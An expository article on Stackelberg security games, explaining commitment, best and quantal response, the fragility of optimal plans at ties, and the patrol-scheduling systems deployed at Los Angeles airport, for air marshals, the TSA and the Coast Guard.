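# What deployed security games reveal about optimizing policies against models of human responses

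## How a security game works

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a contest between an attacker and a defender who has too few guards to protect every target. The defender first fixes a randomized plan for placing the guards. The attacker, who may have watched the guards for weeks, then picks one target. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output first and its rivals adjust to it. Tambe, Jain and colleagues report in *Game Theory for Security* that police at Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals and the US Coast Guard all use games of this type to schedule patrols.

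Security games randomize patrols because anyone who watches a fixed routine for long enough can learn which checkpoint is empty on Tuesdays. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) starts from this weakness in predictable placements of officers, dogs and checkpoints. Under a random plan, a patient observer can still learn the probabilities, for example that guards are at one terminal six days in ten and at another one day in ten, but not where the guards will be on a given day. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) likewise assumes an adversary who knows the probabilities but not the day's patrol plan.

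In a security game, the defender is the leader, the player who fixes a policy first, and the attacker is the follower, the player who responds. Either may be an organization, such as a police force. The defender commits to its policy, which means fixing it in advance so that the attacker can observe it and must take it as given. This policy is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker responds with a pure strategy, a single definite action, in this case an attack on one target. *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)*, by An and Tambe, explains that in the counter-terrorism version the defender may keep the same mixed strategy for months, and one attack ends the game.

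The game assumes that the attacker has watched the defender. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) that surveillance takes resources and undercover officers are hard to observe, so some attackers may act without watching first.

### Guards, targets and payoffs

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) built a laboratory version of a security game, played online and called "The Guards and The Treasure". It is modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. The player takes the attacker's role and chooses one of eight gates to open, knowing that guards stand behind three of them but not which three. For each gate, the screen shows the chance of a guard, the reward if the gate is unguarded, and the penalty if it is guarded.

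Three guards can occupy eight gates in 56 ways, so a mixed strategy for this defender is a list of 56 probabilities. Almost nobody works with that list, because only the coverage probability matters at any one gate. This is the chance that a guard is there, and it equals the sum of the probabilities of all the assignments that put a guard at that gate. Eight coverage probabilities then replace the 56 probabilities in the list, and they add up to three, the number of guards. Real schedules can restrict which coverage probabilities are possible. An air marshal, for example, has to return to the starting point, so guarding an outbound flight limits where the marshal can be later.

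Each target has four payoffs, which together make up the game's payoff structure. The attacker gets a reward for hitting the target when it is unguarded and a penalty for hitting it when it is guarded. The defender gets a reward if the attacked target is guarded and a penalty if it is not. Two simplifying assumptions are that a guard at the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and that the positions of guards elsewhere don't affect the payoffs. For example, if the attacker hits gate 1 when it is unguarded, the defender's loss is the same wherever the three guards are.

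The attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the cost and propaganda value of an attack matter to the attacker but may hardly matter to the defender.

Write x for the coverage probability of a target. The value of attacking it, averaged over the chance of meeting a guard, is

attacker's expected value = x · (attacker's penalty) + (1 − x) · (attacker's reward)

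and the same attack is worth to the defender

defender's expected value = x · (defender's reward) + (1 − x) · (defender's penalty).

In one of the laboratory games, gate 1 has a coverage of 0.59, and the attacker's reward there is 8 and the penalty is −3. The expected value of attacking it is 0.59 × (−3) + 0.41 × 8, or about 1.5 points, so the gate remains attractive even though it is guarded more often than not. Coverage would have to rise to 8/11, about 0.73, to bring that value down to zero. The defender's reward at this gate is 4 and the penalty is −8, so an attack there is worth about −0.9 to the defender.

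### Best response, and what DOBSS computes

A best response is the follower's action with the highest expected payoff, given the leader's policy. An attacker who best responds calculates the value of every target with the formula above and attacks the target with the highest value. A defender who expects this can plan by optimization, searching for the feasible coverage plan that leaves the defender best off after the attacker best responds to it.

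The attacker needs to know only the coverage probabilities and its own payoffs. The defender also needs to know the attacker's payoffs to work out which target the attacker will prefer, and in practice the defender estimates them.

DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver) is the algorithm behind the first deployed system, at Los Angeles airport. It takes both sides' payoffs and, where the defender is unsure whom to expect, a list of attacker types with a probability for each. It then computes the mixed strategy that gives the defender the highest expected payoff if every attacker type best responds.

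With a single attacker type, a simple method finds, for each target, the best policy among those that make this target the attacker's best response, then keeps the best of the results. With several types, the method has to run through every combination of their choices, and eight targets and four types give 4,096 combinations. Paruchuri and colleagues instead put the search into one optimization problem. Its variables are the leader's probabilities and a yes-or-no choice for every action of every type. The constraints allow a "yes" only for an action that gives that type its maximum payoff, so the solver chooses the policy and the responses to it together. The problem remains hard in the worst case, but the solution is exact.

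The table shows the coverage DOBSS produces for the game that contains gate 1. Yang and colleagues published the payoffs and coverage, and the two "value" columns follow from the formulas. The attacker's penalty is −3 at every gate.

| Gate | Coverage | Attacker's reward | Value to attacker | Defender's reward | Defender's penalty | Value to defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 8 | 1.51 | 4 | −8 | −0.92 |
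| 2 | 0.44 | 5 | 1.48 | 3 | −5 | −1.48 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.50 | 1 | −1 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 10 | 1.55 | 5 | −10 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | −5 | −5.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.50 | 2 | −3 | −1.75 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 9 | 1.56 | 5 | −9 | −0.32 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 4 | 1.48 | 2 | −6 | −3.12 |

Seven of the eight gates have the same expected value to the attacker, about 1.5 points, apart from small differences caused by rounding the coverage to two decimals. Three guards cannot reduce the value of the attacker's best option any further. Gate 5 gets no guard. Its reward is only 1, so a best-responding attacker would not choose it even if it were certain to be unguarded, and guarding it would waste coverage. The defender's penalty at gate 5 is −5.

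### Ties

The attacker in this example is indifferent among seven gates, but the defender's loss depends heavily on which one the attacker chooses. The defender loses about a quarter of a point from an attack on gate 4 and more than three points from an attack on gate 8. Calculating the plan's value therefore requires an assumption about which of the tied gates the attacker will choose.

The usual convention is that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a policy for the leader and a response rule for the follower that meet three conditions: the leader cannot do better with another policy, given how the follower would respond to it; the follower always best responds; and the follower breaks ties by this convention. DOBSS computes the leader's policy in this equilibrium. In this example, the attacker attacks gate 4, and the plan is worth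 about −0.25 to the defender.

The standard defense of assuming that a terrorist breaks ties in the police's favor, odd as it sounds, is that the defender can break the tie with almost no loss by adjusting the plan. If the defender reduces the coverage of gate 4 by one hundredth, an attack there becomes worth 0.13 points more to the attacker, who now strictly prefers it, while the defender loses 0.15 points. A smaller adjustment reduces the loss further.

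This defense does not always work. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that spreading guards efficiently normally produces ties, and that scheduling constraints can make it impossible to break them so that the attacker chooses the intended target. In the paper's example, one guard protects four targets and can only follow certain schedules, each covering a fixed set of targets. The defender's equilibrium payoff is supposed to be −1/3. But every small change to the plan pushes the attacker toward a target other than the intended one, and the best payoff the defender can get from such changes is close to −2/3. A quite different plan, which looks worse on paper, secures almost −1/2. The convention can therefore misstate a plan's value and also pick the wrong plan, even against an attacker who never makes a mistake.

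### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Best response is an extreme case of a response model, a rule that predicts what followers will do under each possible policy. Under best response, every attacker chooses a gate worth 1.50 over one worth 1.49. People in experiments are less consistent, and much of the later work replaces best response with quantal response, under which followers choose better actions more often but not always. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought the idea into game theory from the statistics of choice and applied it to every player. Yang and colleagues apply it only to the attacker, because the defender uses a computer to optimize.

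If U_i is the attacker's expected value for target i, the probability of an attack on target i is

q_i = e^(λ·U_i) / Σ_k e^(λ·U_k)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all targets and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number λ is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 the payoffs drop out and the attacker picks at random, each of the eight gates with probability 12.5 percent. At λ = 1 every additional point of expected value multiplies the chance of an attack by e, about 2.7. Gate 5, half a point behind the others, then draws about 8 percent of attacks and each of the other gates about 13 percent. As λ goes to infinity the chance of any inferior choice goes to zero, and quantal response turns into best response.

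The size of λ is meaningful only relative to the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. In games with payoffs between −10 and 10, Yang and colleagues fitted λ to people's choices and got 0.55 from one set of data and 0.76 from another. At those values, people are only about twice as likely to choose a gate as one worth a point less.

The defender therefore maximizes an average over all targets, each weighted by its chance of attack, instead of the value at one predicted target. For the DOBSS plan in the table, this average is about −1.7 at λ = 0 and −1.5 at λ = 1. Even as λ approaches infinity, it is about −1.2, well short of −0.25, because quantal response divides the attacks evenly among tied gates rather than breaking ties in anyone's favor.

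Changing the response model also changes the plan. When Yang and colleagues optimized against quantal response with λ = 0.76, coverage rose from zero to 0.08 at gate 5 and from 0.36 to 0.45 at gate 8. It fell from 0.10 to zero at gate 3, where the defender has little to lose.

### Predicted and realized value

Any plan therefore has two values. Its predicted value is what the leader's calculation gives, and its realized value is what the leader gets when people actually respond. The DOBSS plan has a predicted value of about −0.25. If the attacker opens gate 5, out of carelessness or a liking for unguarded doors, the plan's realized value is −5, while the mistake lowers the attacker's own payoff by half a point.

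Optimization tends to create this kind of exposure because it takes guards away from places where the response model predicts no attack. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves a general result along these lines. It calls an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another reply that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. When both sides' payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal commitment is unique, and it is unstable if it involves any randomizing. The leader can move away from the optimum to make the intended reply strictly best for the follower. But the smaller the move, the less a follower has to give up to do the leader serious harm. In the eight-gate game, with one hundredth taken off gate 4, an attacker who chooses gate 8 gives up about 0.13 points and leaves the defender more than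 2.5 points worse off.

The theorem does not strictly apply to security games, because it assumes that every entry in the leader's payoff table is drawn independently. In a security game, the same few numbers recur wherever the same target is covered or left open. The eight-gate game still has the same weakness. Its defender can compute the optimal plan exactly without knowing what payoff it will bring, because that depends on which gate people open.

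## What theory says commitment is worth, and what it depends on

In theory, a leader usually gains by fixing a policy in advance, even though doing so gives up the freedom to react, because the follower has to take the policy as given and adapt to it. Games small enough to solve by hand show where the gain comes from and how easily the leader can lose it.

### The gain in a small game

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) uses an example with two actions for each side. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

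| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which earns one point more than b whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays c, so the leader gets 2. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

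If the leader instead commits to b and the follower can see this, the follower's best response becomes d, and the leader gets 3. The leader does better still by committing to an even mix of a and b. The follower then averages 1 from d and only 0.5 from c, so the follower still chooses d, and the leader averages 3.5.

The leader can keep raising p, the probability of a, as long as the follower still plays d. The follower earns p from c and 2(1 − p) from d, so d remains a best response up to p = 2/3. The leader earns 3 + p when the follower plays d, so the optimal commitment is p = 2/3, for a payoff of about 3.67. The follower is then indifferent between c and d, but choosing c would leave the leader with only 1 + p, about 1.67, which is less than the leader gets with no commitment.

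The follower may gain or lose from the leader's commitment. Its payoff is 1 without commitment, 2 when the leader commits to b, 1 under the even mix and 0.67 at the leader's optimum. In this game, both sides do better when the leader commits to b than without commitment, but the leader's optimal commitment leaves the follower slightly worse off.

The leader has to commit to the mixture itself. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that tossing a coin and then openly committing to the result is different, because the follower sees the result before choosing. In this game the follower would answer a with c and b with d, so the leader would get 2 on some days and 3 on others, which averages less than the 3.5 from committing to the mixture. A police force has the same problem if the day's roster leaks, because attackers can then respond to the actual patrols.

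Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that, in general, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They are also at least as high as in any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. For Nash equilibria, this is because the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in the equilibrium. If the follower best responds and breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader does at least as well, and a better commitment may exist. The guarantee applies when the leader knows the follower's payoffs and the follower best responds. The 1.67 above shows how weak the guarantee is when those conditions don't hold.

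### When commitment changes nothing

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, committing optimally to a mixed strategy gives the leader no advantage over moving at the same time as the follower. The follower's best response is also the worst response for the leader, so the leader's optimal commitment is the maximin policy, the one with the best worst case. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that this policy secures the same payoff when both sides move at once, so, as Conitzer explains, optimal commitments and Nash strategies coincide. How the follower breaks ties doesn't matter either, because all its best responses give the leader the same payoff.

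Deployed security games are not zero-sum, but in many of them every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash strategy, as it is in zero-sum games. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this for games in which a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. The defender's Nash strategies in these games are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. They are also interchangeable, meaning that any of them forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker, so the defender cannot pick the wrong one. Los Angeles airport meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time. Police there can use the same coverage whether or not the attacker has watched them, as long as the attacker plays an equilibrium strategy.

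In a game like the one with eight gates, the attacker's payoffs alone determine the optimal coverage. The defender's losses only determine which of the tied gates the defender hopes the attacker will choose. Gate 5 would still have no guard if the defender's penalty there were −50. Under quantal response, the defender's payoffs also affect the optimal coverage, which is why guards moved to gates 5 and 8.

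The same coverage can still give the defender different payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium of the eight-gate game, the attacker must spread attacks so that the defender has no reason to move a guard. The payoffs in the table imply that about 43 percent of attacks go to gate 3 and only 6 percent to gate 4, which gives the defender about −1.2. With commitment, the defender's predicted payoff is −0.25. The attacker gets about 1.5 in both cases. Commitment raises the defender's payoff by about one point, all of it from steering an indifferent attacker to gate 4.

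Air marshals do not meet the condition, since they have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the condition fails. A single guard can cover targets 1 and 2 together, or targets 3 and 4 together, but no target alone. The defender earns at least 9 if target 1 is attacked and at most −2 if target 2 is attacked. The attacker earns 5 from target 1 if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded, 4 from target 2 if it is unguarded and 3 if it is guarded, and never more than 1 from either of the other targets.

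If both sides move at once, the guard stays with targets 1 and 2, because nobody would attack targets 3 and 4. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who can commit does better by sending the guard to targets 3 and 4 half of the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then both worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by choosing target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. The attacker is also better off, with 3.5 instead of 3. In randomly generated games, Korzhyk and colleagues found that an optimal commitment was almost always a Nash strategy too. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

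### Seen and believed

A commitment is worth something only if the leader sticks to it and the follower believes that it will. Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game merely announces that it will play b. Once the follower has settled on d, the leader gains a point by switching to a. The follower foresees this and plays c, as Conitzer notes of a nearly identical game. A defender at the eight gates has a similar incentive to abandon its announced odds. If it expected the attack at gate 4, it would rather put a guard there every day than on 65 days in 100. Economists usually explain the follower's belief by reputation, which a patient leader can build by facing a long series of followers who each see its record.

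Even a leader who is bound to its choice needs the follower to see it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover's advantage disappears if the second mover observes the first move with even slight noise. In the two-by-two game, the follower might receive a signal of the leader's action that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If both sides fully expected b, the follower would attribute any signal of a to error and play d regardless. The leader could then switch to a without changing the follower's response, and get 4, so playing b with certainty cannot be part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is a and c, where the leader again gets 2.

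Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion holds only if mixed equilibria are left out. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the two-by-two game's mixed equilibrium, the leader plays b about 98 percent of the time and a about 2 percent. Signals of a are then right two times in three, so the follower has reason to act on them and answers them with c about half of the time. This punishes a just enough to keep the leader from playing it more often, and the leader earns 2.99, almost the full 3.

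Theory alone does not determine whether to expect 2 or 2.99. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test of four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's that differed in signal quality. Among experienced players, it found no support for the claim that noise destroys the advantage of commitment. However, those players saw a signal of a single action, while an attacker watching an airport has to estimate a set of probabilities from a limited number of days.

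*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees a fixed number of independent draws from the leader's mixed strategy, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and best responds to them. In one example, the optimal commitment is worth 1/2 to the leader if the follower sees it perfectly, but 0 on average if the follower sees only a sample. A larger sample does not help, because the optimal commitment lies exactly on the border between two of the follower's replies, and about half of all samples fall on the wrong side, however small the sampling error.

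The effect is large in the two-by-two game. If the leader plays the "optimal" mix, a follower who watches for 30 days has about a 43 percent chance of seeing the leader choose a more than two-thirds of the time, and will then play c. The mix therefore earns the leader about 2.8 on average, less than committing to b alone. The even mix, well away from the border, earns about 3.46.

For games in which the leader has two actions, Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this loss persists as observations accumulate, provided that the optimum is mixed and the leader's payoff drops at the border. They propose moving the commitment away from the border by a distance that shrinks as the follower observes more. The leader's loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. They also bound what a leader could gain by keeping the follower confused. That bound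 shrinks at the same rate, so the leader can gain little by confusing a follower who has watched for long. In simulated security games with five targets and random payoffs, the unadjusted optimum did much worse on average than the adjusted plans, even with many observations. The loss does not arise in zero-sum games, because there a follower who misreads the leader can only help the leader.

As the previous section showed, taking one hundredth off the probability that gate 4 is guarded makes that gate the attacker's strict favorite. But someone who checks the gate once a day would need about 2,300 days, more than six years, to bring the typical sampling error at that gate alone down to one hundredth.

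Followers may also see some differences between the leader's actions and miss others. For instance, an attacker might see whether a patrol leaves the station but not where it goes. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) analyzes leaders who can commit only to the part of their strategy that followers can observe. In the worst case, a small loss of observability greatly reduces the leader's utility. In simulations with random games, however, the leader got most of the value of full commitment even when followers could distinguish only two groups of actions.

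### What a tie can cost

Perfect observation does not remove the weakness at ties. Tambe and colleagues give a small example with two targets. Suppose the defender has one guard. If the attacker chooses target 1, the defender gets 10 if the guard is there and 0 if not. If the attacker chooses target 2, the defender gets 0 if the guard is there and −10 if not. The attacker gets −1 for attacking a guarded target and 1 for attacking an unguarded one.

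If x is the coverage of target 1, an attack there is worth 10x to the defender, and an attack on target 2 is worth −10x. The attacker prefers whichever target has less coverage. A defender who assumes the attacker will best respond therefore raises x to one half, the highest value at which target 1 is still attractive. Both targets are then worth 0 to the attacker, and by convention the tie goes to target 1, so the defender's predicted value is 5. If attacks split evenly between the two targets, the defender's realized value is 0.

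Under quantal response, the defender's expected payoff works out as

10x · tanh(λ(1 − 2x)),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows. At x = 0.5 the argument is zero, so even coverage earns nothing at any finite λ. With λ = 0.76, one of the values that Yang and colleagues fitted to laboratory choices, the best coverage of target 1 is about 0.26. The guard then spends nearly three days in four at target 2, and about two-thirds of attacks go to target 1.

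| Coverage of target 1 | Best response, ties in the defender's favor | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | Attacker always hits target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 0.07 | −4.9 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 0.9 | −2.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the maximin policy, which keeps the guard at target 2 and earns zero against every attacker. The second row is the usual fix, a small step away from the tie. With it, the defender gets nearly all of the predicted value against a perfect best responder but almost none against a quantal one. But if the defender plans for quantal response and the attacker turns out to be perfectly rational, the defender gets 2.6 when it could have had 5.

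*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proves this pattern as a theorem. It compares the strong Stackelberg equilibrium with the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the leader's best commitment when the follower responds by quantal response. The quantal equilibrium needs no rule for ties because the follower's choice probabilities change smoothly with the policy. When a plan that is optimal against best response faces a quantal follower, its realized value approaches the plain average of the leader's payoffs over all the tied targets as λ goes to infinity. The predicted value is the highest of those payoffs, so it overstates the plan's worth by the difference between the highest and the average, which is 5 points in the two-target game and about 1 point at the eight gates.

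Greater follower rationality does not close this gap, because at an exact tie no choice is worse for the follower, but the leader can close it by changing the plan. At λ = 10, the best coverage of target 1 is about 0.41, which earns 3.9. Rahman and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches the strong Stackelberg value as λ grows, as long as the leader can come arbitrarily close to that value with plans that leave the follower a single best response. Guo and colleagues' scheduling example violates this condition. The leader must also move far enough from the tie to create a difference in the follower's payoffs on the order of 1/λ, so when the follower is careless (low λ), the leader has to give up a lot of coverage where it most wants it.

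### Why the optimum tends to sit on a tie

The instability theorem of Bulinski and colleagues shows that ties like those in the examples are the normal case for mixed commitments. In the two-by-two game, the leader's expected payoff changes linearly with the probabilities over any range where the follower's reply stays the same, so the maximum is at an end of that range. Each end is either a pure strategy or a point where the follower is about to switch replies and is therefore indifferent between them. The leader's payoffs under the two replies would be equal at a switching point only by coincidence.

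The theorem holds for any fixed follower payoffs, as long as the leader's are random. If both are random, a pure optimum is stable with probability one. Bulinski and colleagues then ask how much the leader could lose at an unstable optimum. If leader payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the chance of a mixed optimum at which the loss is no larger than Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W. Negligible losses are therefore rare when payoffs vary widely.

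Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in almost every game the leader can get arbitrarily close to its optimal payoff even if the follower breaks ties against it. The instability is compatible with this result because it concerns the particular plan that achieves the payoff, not the value of commitment. In the two-by-two game, a leader who plays a with probability 0.65 earns 3.65 against every best responder, friendly or hostile, but earns 2 points less if the follower gives up 0.05 of its own payoff to pick c.

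### How much the correction gains in simulation

Rahman and colleagues tested the practical difference in a model of computer security. A defender places a decoy on one machine in a network, at random, and an attacker chooses a machine to attack. The payoffs come from published severity scores for real software flaws. They tested four games, combining networks of 8 and 16 machines with two versions of the scoring system. The larger network contains backup copies of the same machines, as real networks do, and these copies naturally create ties.

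For each game they computed quantal plans for six assumed values of λ between 0.5 and 50 and tested each plan against attackers with each of the same six values. Across the games this gives 144 combinations, and the quantal plan earned more than the strong Stackelberg plan in all of them. The assumed λ was wrong in 120 of these combinations. In the other 24 it matched the attacker's, so the quantal plan could not have earned less than any other plan.

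The margins vary widely. In the 16-machine game with the newer scores, the quantal plan beat the strong Stackelberg plan by 0.03 to 0.49 points, on payoffs of about −77. Both plans put the decoys on the same five machines with nearly the same probabilities. The strong Stackelberg plan was predicted to earn −76.9 but earned about −77.4, and the tie accounts for the half-point difference. With the older scores, nine machines were tied, and the defender's payoffs across them ranged from −63 to −92. In that case, the plan was predicted to earn about −63 but earned about −80.

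The paper also reports gains of 46 to 175 percent from a separate exercise, which varied the rewards, penalties and costs in the 16-machine game over 25 configurations and averaged over four values of λ. These percentages are a poor measure of how much better off a defender would be, because adding the same constant to all of the defender's payoffs would change every percentage but leave the game unchanged. The direction of the result is better evidence than its size, and the paper itself describes the absolute margins as modest.

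The defender may be wrong about more than λ, so Rahman and colleagues also tested a plan built for λ = 2 against 18 simulated attackers, most of whom did not choose targets the way the plan assumed. It did better than the strong Stackelberg plan against 12 of them, including attackers with a different kind of random error and attackers who settle for any target that is good enough. It did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points against four attackers who concentrate on a single best target, and the two plans nearly tied against the other two. None of these tests involved human subjects, and the guidance on realistic values of λ comes from earlier experiments on physical security.

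## The deployed systems and how they were judged

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began placing vehicle checkpoints on a schedule computed from a security game. The US air marshals adopted a similar program in 2009 and the Coast Guard in 2011, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, tested a fourth. Researchers at the University of Southern California led the work on all four. They could calculate a schedule's predicted value but not observe its actual value, because almost nobody attacks these targets.

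### ARMOR: checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) chooses which roads into the airport get a checkpoint, and since November 2007 it has also assigned bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. As Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the program sets up a new game for each time slot, in which each type of attacker picks one road or terminal, or does not attack. The largest game, used to assign the dogs, had 784 possible deployments for the police and eight options for each attacker type. DOBSS solves the game, and ARMOR then draws the schedule at random from the resulting mixed strategy.

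The police's own experts supplied the payoffs. These depend on the attacker's capabilities, the damage an attacker could do by using the road, and the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, which falls as traffic gets heavier. The experts also estimated the attackers' payoffs because, as Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) note in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, nobody can get these from the attackers. The game is not zero-sum, because even an attacker who gets caught may benefit from the publicity. ARMOR relies on DOBSS, so it assumes that every attacker type knows the coverage probabilities and best responds to them.

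Officers can force a checkpoint at a particular time, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. They can also edit the finished schedule. These changes can alter the probabilities the system committed to. In an example from Pita and colleagues, DOBSS assigns two checkpoints to three roads, choosing A and B with probability 0.70, A and C with probability 0.15, and B and C with probability 0.15. Road C then has a checkpoint 30 percent of the time. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on C, the checkpoints always go on A and B, and C is always open. Doing this once matters little, but doing it every Monday would replace the computed policy with a different one that an observer could learn.

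ARMOR therefore displays a warning when someone forces an unlikely combination or forbids a likely one, but leaves the decision to the officer. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that the police rarely used the override, although including it helped to win their acceptance.

### IRIS: air marshals on international flights

IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) assigns air marshals to international flights. The Federal Air Marshal Service began using it in a pilot program in October 2009. Every flight needs four payoffs, so a test with one week of real flights to a single region, 2,571 in all, needed 10,284 payoffs. Instead of having staff enter each one, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, in *IRIS*, had them rate attributes that many flights share, such as the cities they serve, and used a formula to combine the ratings into payoffs for each flight. The test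 then needed only 114 entries, a number that did not depend on how many flights there were.

IRIS also assumes perfect best response. It models marshals as choosing round trips, because that is how they fly, and attackers as choosing individual flights. Tsai and colleagues show why a simpler model that treats each trip as a target fails. Suppose one trip consists of two flights of medium value, and another combines an extremely valuable flight with a nearly worthless one. If the two trips have the same total value, the simpler model divides the marshals evenly between them, but a real attacker would pick the most valuable flight. A response model can therefore be wrong even if the attacker is perfectly rational, because it gives the attacker the wrong options.

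Staff can change the payoffs of a single flight, reassign marshals by hand, or draw another schedule from the same mixed strategy. Redrawing is harmless in itself, but redrawing until a schedule looks right would change the probabilities, as an override does.

### GUARDS: security activities at airports nationwide

GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) covers work that TSA officers cannot do everywhere all the time, such as perimeter patrols and checks on cargo and employees. The TSA wanted a program that could serve more than 400 airports, so the researchers could not meet with the staff at each one. *GUARDS*, by Pita, Tambe and colleagues, describes how airport staff instead answer standard questions about each area, including how many people an attack there might kill and whether access is controlled. A formula turns the answers into payoffs for both sides.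 Asking staff for the payoffs directly may not work, because they may rate every successful attack as −10 for themselves and +10 for the attacker, and the program could not rank the areas from those ratings.

The attacker in GUARDS again best responds, but has more options than in ARMOR. It chooses which area to attack and which security activities to evade, and each evasion lowers its payoff. If an area's only officer always screens passengers because that is the most effective activity, an attacker can come in over the perimeter. The optimal plan therefore randomizes over activities as well as areas. Local staff control the inputs within limits that headquarters sets, but the paper describes no way for them to override the finished schedule.

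GUARDS spent years in testing. An early version was in trials at the Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports in 2009, and *GUARDS and PROTECT* (An, Pita and colleagues, 2011) reported tests at an undisclosed airport.

### PROTECT: Coast Guard patrols and quantal response

PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) has scheduled Coast Guard boats in the port of Boston since April 2011. It sets when a patrol starts, which of nine areas the boat visits and what the crew does in each. Shieh, An and colleagues explain in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* that longer activities have a better chance of catching an attacker. A target's coverage therefore combines the chance that a boat visits it with the chance that the visit would catch an attacker.

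A contracted risk analysis firm set the payoffs based on factors such as economic damage and loss of life. The chapter describes no override for staff, but crews influenced the design. The first version sent boats to individual targets, which crews saw as micromanagement, so the designers grouped nearby targets into areas. The Los Angeles police had reacted the same way to an early, very detailed schedule for the dogs.

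PROTECT was the first deployed system to replace perfect best response with quantal response. Its designers regarded the assumption of perfect rationality as a known weakness of the earlier systems, and they cited work by Yang and colleagues in which quantal response had outperformed competing models of human attackers in security games. They were also acting on advice from Coast Guard headquarters and a team of mock attackers.

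As a first step, the designers treated the Boston game as zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the optimal plan against an attacker who always best-responds is also the maximin policy, which gives the best worst-case outcome. PROTECT gives up some of that worst-case protection to do better against attackers who sometimes choose inferior targets.

The model also needs a value for the rationality parameter λ, and there were no attacks from which to estimate one. Coast Guard experts ruled out both random choice and perfect rationality. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 already concentrates on a single target, so the team settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. They chose λ = 1.5 because, of the values they tried, it gave the highest average payoff against simulated attackers from across that range. This value is a planning compromise rather than a measurement of how terrorists choose, and Shieh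 and colleagues call the selection of λ a complex issue that needs more work.

In 2012, Tambe and colleagues reported that ARMOR and IRIS were in use, PROTECT had spread from Boston to New York, and GUARDS was still under evaluation. Their account is too old to show which of the systems still run in 2026.

### What human schedules gave away

The strongest evidence for these systems concerns the schedules they replaced. Before ARMOR, the Los Angeles police staffed one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that its location followed a fixed, repeating sequence that ignored which targets mattered most. The police told Jain and colleagues that they had also made random changes to the cycle. Even so, the old schedules had a clear pattern, because no checkpoint ever stayed on the same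 road two days running.

That rule gives away information, though it may look like good randomization. If the police choose among five roads at random, with equal probability, they should repeat the previous day's choice one day in five on average. If they never repeat it, anyone who sees a checkpoint on Monday knows one road that will have no checkpoint on Tuesday. Jain and colleagues cite psychological studies finding that people are generally poor at producing random sequences.

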